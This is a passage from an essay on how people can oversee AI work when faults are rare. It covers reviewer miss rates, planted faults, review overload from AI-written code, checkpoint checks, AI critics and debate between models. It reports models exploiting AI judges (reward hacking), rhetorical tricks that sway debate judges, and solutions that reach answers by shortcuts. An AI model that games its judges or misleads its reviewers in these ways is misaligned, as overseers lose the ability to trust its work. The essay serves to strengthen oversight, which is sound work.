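| Two reviewers read everything, and either can flag | 96 | 3,956 | 200,000 |
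| Two read everything, and a third must confirm each flag | 77 | 79 | 204,052 |

Rereading the flagged records adds only 2 per cent to the work and removes nearly all the false alarms, but it also wrongly clears 16 real faults. The last arrangement takes twice as much work as a single reviewer and finds fewer faults, because the third person wrongly clears 19 of them. Giving the flagged records to a specialist with more time would be better. If the specialist recognises 98 per cent of real faults, 94 of the 96 will remain flagged.

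Comparing two reviewers' lists also gives an estimate of how many faults both have missed. If each finds 80 faults and 64 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 80 × 80 / 64, or 100. But suppose ten of the 100 faults look harmless to everyone, and each reviewer still finds 80 of the other 90. About 71 faults will then appear on both lists, and the reviewers will find about 89 between them instead of 96. The estimated total will be 90, which leaves out the ten faults that neither reviewer can recognise.

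### Why people miss rare faults

The 80 per cent catch rate may be an overestimate, because people miss more targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7 per cent of targets when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only 1 per cent of images did. A company that tested reviewers on a set of records in which half were faulty could therefore badly overestimate how many faults they would catch at work.

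*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons of searches for rare and common targets, drawn from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more inclined to answer that there was no target, but their ability to tell targets from other items did not change significantly. Professionals, such as radiologists and airport screeners, were not significantly less prone to this shift than novices.

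A reviewer can therefore find fewer faults without becoming worse at recognising them. In the standard model of such decisions, the reviewer in the example would find 63 faults with about 500 false alarms if they demanded more evidence before flagging a record, and 89 faults with about 5,000 false alarms if they flagged on weaker suspicion. When missing a fault is much worse than using a few minutes of a specialist's time, the manager should ask for more flags. Adding a second reviewer would still find more faults for the same number of false alarms. At about 4,000 false alarms, one reviewer would find 87 faults and two would find 96.

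Feedback after every item increased the bias in Caruso and colleagues' analysis. Most of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, which probably teaches people to expect nothing. Feedback summaries after a block of items had no reliable effect, but all the evidence on them came from one publication.

The size of the effect in oversight work is uncertain. Most experiments involved finding an object or letter in an image, which takes seconds, and few used targets rarer than 1 in 100. Smaller studies reported larger effects, which may mean that studies with weak results went unpublished. But nothing in this research suggests that reviewers who see one fault in a thousand records would avoid the effect.

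### Planting faults in the work

Airports have long dealt with this problem by planting targets. Threat image projection software inserts a stored picture of a gun or bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. If the screener spots it, the software immediately reveals that it was a test. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that this makes targets more frequent, gives screeners feedback that real threats are too rare to provide, and measures each screener's performance. Gold items in labelling work are mainly used to measure performance.

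Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested whether planted targets help people find real ones. Students searched for a T among L-like shapes, and the researchers scattered 50 planted targets among 250 ordinary displays. With planted targets, the students found more of the real ones, with no significant rise in false alarms. In a later experiment with two possible targets, T and O, planting raised detection from 68.0 to 75.6 per cent. Eye tracking showed that people looked earlier at shapes that resembled the target planted most often, but did not inspect more of each display.

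Planted faults may help reviewers find only faults of the same kind. When every planted target was a T, people became no better at finding an O. Similarly, if a company plants only deleted files, its reviewers may become good at noticing deleted files but no better at noticing an agent that emails a customer's data to a stranger. The company should plant every serious kind of fault it can think of, and add new kinds as real ones turn up.

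Planting known errors is not clearly better than adding a second reader. The full title of *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* states that "Inserting Catch Trials Does Not Improve Sensitivity over Double Screening". Becker and colleagues note that the evidence on second readers is also mixed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies for missing rare targets, and that only bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised detection. Those bursts also raised false alarms. In one of the failed remedies, two people searched together, so its failure is not evidence against having two reviewers work separately.

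Incentives can help too. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that unequal rewards improved the detection of rare targets, although rarity had a larger effect than reward. A company could pay reviewers a bonus for each confirmed fault. False feedback, such as telling people they missed a target when they didn't, also reduces misses, but reviewers who discover the deception may stop believing reports of real misses.

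In the example, the company could add 1,000 records with planted faults to the 100,000. Faulty records would then make up 1.1 per cent of the work instead of 0.1 per cent, and there would be only 1 per cent more to read. If 20 reviewers shared the work equally, each would meet 50 planted faults but only about five real ones. A reviewer who caught 40 of the 50 could plausibly have a true catch rate between 67 and 89 per cent. That estimate is precise enough to identify someone who has stopped paying attention.

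The team can also use the planted faults to estimate how many real ones remain. If it catches 80 per cent of the planted faults and finds 80 real ones, there were probably about 100 real faults, so about 20 remain. But planted faults may be easier to spot. If the team catches only half of the real ones, there were 160, and 80 remain.

### Work that takes days to redo

Maskelyne could have every month of the Almanac calculated twice because a second calculation cost no more than the first. AI has changed this balance. The evaluation group METR measures a task's length by how long people take to finish it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that, on METR's original chart, the length of task that leading models could complete doubled every four months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant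 model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models are still getting better quickly. Suppose a company has a model do 1,000 jobs that would each take a skilled person 20 hours. Redoing them all by hand would take 20,000 hours, or about 11 years of one person's full-time work. Yet if the model often fails at jobs of that length, someone still has to check its work.

Much work has no checkable answer. Newsroom America reports that METR had models design new tests of AI, and that its staff considered none of the tests useful. Human judgment is most valuable on such tasks, and hardest to replace with an automatic check.

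He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied what happened to reviewing at a software company that had told its programmers to double their output with AI. Programmers there submit each change to the code for review before it takes effect. Between early 2025 and April 2026, the number of changes grew 3.1 times and the number of reviewers only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled:

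| Share of code changes with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

People reviewed at least as much code in total as before. For every 1,000 changes before, there were 3,100 afterwards, so the number with a written human comment rose from about 390 to 650. But the number that no person reviewed rose from about 110 to 990.

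The share of changes that programmers later reversed did not rise, and programmers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. It is weaker evidence that the lost reviews were unnecessary, because these measures miss security holes, service failures and code that will be hard to maintain. A company in this position should decide which changes can skip human review, instead of leaving that decision to the busiest reviewers, and have people read a random sample of those changes.

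### Checking intermediate results

A reviewer who can't redo a long job can still check points along the way, as Prony's office did with its pivots. Suppose an AI agent prepares a company's annual accounts from thousands of receipts. The reviewer compares each month-end balance with the bank statement. If May matches and June does not, the mistake first appeared in June, so the reviewer needs to reread only that month.

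When nobody has marked points to check in advance, the reviewer can start in the middle. If the result there is right, the fault must come later, so the reviewer next checks the middle of the remaining steps. Ten checks are enough to find the first wrong step among 1,000 if a mistake makes every later result wrong.

These checks work because the bank statement comes from outside the agent's work. They would not detect a personal holiday entered as office supplies, because the false label leaves the balance unchanged. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) makes a similar point about training models to evaluate each step. The evidence for this approach comes mainly from mathematics and code, where a single step can be right or wrong. Open-ended work often has no such steps.

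Even when every step is correct, the method may be wrong for the purpose. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) examines solutions to hard science problems that reach the answer by a shortcut. A problem might require a mathematical derivation, but the model finds the number by repeatedly halving the range in which it could lie. Only about 42 per cent of the solutions flagged by a checker that looked for wrong steps were such shortcuts. A reviewer has to know what the work is for, because a shortcut is harmless to someone who needs only the number but matters when people take the answer as proof that the model can do the derivation.

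### Reaching the result another way

Sang checked his logarithms by calculating them through different primes, and some AI work can be checked in a similar way. Suppose a model rewrites a company's payroll program in a newer programming language. A reviewer can run the old and new programs on 10,000 past payslips and compare the results without reading any code. If a fault affects one payslip in 1,000, this test is almost certain to reveal it. It will miss a fault that both programs share, or one that appears only when the tax rules change.

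For most jobs there is no old program, and the cheapest second route is another AI model, but models often make the same mistakes. *SLMJury* (2026) tested panels of three small AI models judging whether answers were correct. The best single judge was right 89.55 per cent of the time and the ten panels scored between 88.82 and 89.61 per cent, so even the best panel barely improved on that judge. A second model is more useful if it has to work from different material, such as suppliers' invoices instead of the receipts the first model used.

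### AI critics

An AI critic points to possible faults and leaves the decision to a person. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained models at OpenAI to criticise code. On code with naturally occurring mistakes, people preferred the models' critiques to human ones in 63 per cent of cases. The critics also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated flawless. But they sometimes reported bugs that did not exist. People working with a critic reported fewer of these false bugs than the critic alone and caught about as many real ones.

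Later critics have reviewed harder material. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers from Nature family journals. Of the points that only AI reviewers raised, 81.8 per cent were correct. However, two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same passage 20.9 per cent of the time, compared with 3.4 per cent for two people and 5.1 per cent for a person and an AI. Adding one AI reviewer to a human reviewer therefore brings nearly as different a view as adding a second person, but further AI reviewers add less.

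A correct criticism may still be unimportant. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a trial of AI reviews at AAAI-26, a large AI conference. In a survey, 53.9 per cent of respondents called the reviews useful, but only 13.8 per cent said that one had changed their view of a paper. Almost half thought the AI had missed something that a human reviewer would probably have caught.

The 81.8 per cent figure would also fall sharply where faults are rare. Nearly every scientific paper has something to criticise, whereas 99.9 per cent of the agent's records in the earlier example are sound. A critic that wrongly objected to 2 per cent of them would raise 2,000 false alarms, just as a human reviewer would. Before using a critic, a manager should test it on records with a realistic share of faults.

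A reviewer, like a second annotator, should note their own concerns before reading the critic's list, because someone who starts with the list may check only those points. If the critic quotes the passage it objects to, the reviewer can quickly reject an invented fault.

### Debate between models

In debate, two AI models argue for opposite answers and a person decides which is right. The hope is that a false claim is harder to defend than a true one when an opponent is looking for its flaws. The judge can then decide by following the argument, without having to work out the answer independently.

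Reading arguments for both sides can help reviewers even without a live debate. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave people difficult questions and help from an older GPT-4 model that was right 75 per cent of the time. Some participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but not overall. In a second experiment, people researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. A method of oversight should therefore at least beat always believing the model, which would have scored 75 per cent in the first experiment.

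Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran a larger test with 507 human judges. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known developments in science and technology, and about half of the judges began with a false belief about the topic:

| Help for the judges | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| One AI adviser arguing for one answer | 51.3% | 48.8% |
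| Debate, each judge deciding alone | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Debate clearly helped, but 57.6 per cent accuracy is not far above the 50 per cent that guessing would give. Of the judges who had read a debate, 61.3 per cent were right, compared with 74.0 per cent of those who put their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. A manager could therefore accept only confident verdicts and send the rest to a specialist.

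Discussion among the judges after the debate did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0 per cent before it and 62.2 per cent after. When Carro and colleagues made panels of identical AI judges reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49.0 to 44.0 per cent. Judges in the minority tended to give in, more often when they were right than when they were wrong. It therefore seems best to collect the verdicts separately and count them.

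Debate has a more serious weakness if human judges make systematic errors. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge AI debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side repeated an early claim, padded its argument, used jargon or reasoned fallaciously. These rhetorical tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points (plausible range 2.9 to 14.2) towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right. The study was too small to show that any single trick worked.

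Extra judges help little when the same trick works on most of them. Suppose 60 per cent of judges choose the true answer in a plain debate, but only 51.4 per cent do when the false side gains 8.6 points through tricks. A majority of nine independent judges would be right 73 per cent of the time in the plain debate and 53 per cent of the time in the debate with tricks.

The experiment may overstate the danger because Liu and colleagues kept only tricks that had changed at least one AI judge's verdict. They also left the opponent's speeches unchanged, so the opponent could not point out the trick, as debate is supposed to allow. But training could make the danger worse, since a model rewarded for winning debates will learn whatever persuades the judge, much as models learn to please annotators. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that models trained through debate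 exploited an AI judge's faults less than models given ordinary training with AI feedback. Its researchers still expect models to exploit the judge unless developers restrict what debaters can do.

Debate also requires debaters who are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Carro and colleagues cite *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) for the finding that debate helps AI judges only under this condition. Managers can test for both problems by holding debates on questions with known answers, instructing a model to win for the false side using any argument, and counting how often it succeeds.

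### Redoing a small sample

None of these substitutes shows by itself how many faults it misses, so a company still needs to redo some of the work. Redoing 30 of the 1,000 long jobs would take 600 hours, or 3 per cent of the time needed to redo them all. The people who redo a job should not see the AI's version until they have finished.

If the model fails half the time, about 15 of the 30 jobs will be wrong. Suppose the ordinary review had caught 12 of those. Its true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55 to 93 per cent. That range is wide, but a sample of this size is enough to expose a review that catches only a third of the failures. As models improve, the sample will contain fewer failures. If only one job in 100 is wrong, 30 jobs will usually contain none, and the company will have to plant faults instead. Changing one entry in a finished set of accounts takes a few minutes,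 and the company will know exactly what the reviewer should have found.
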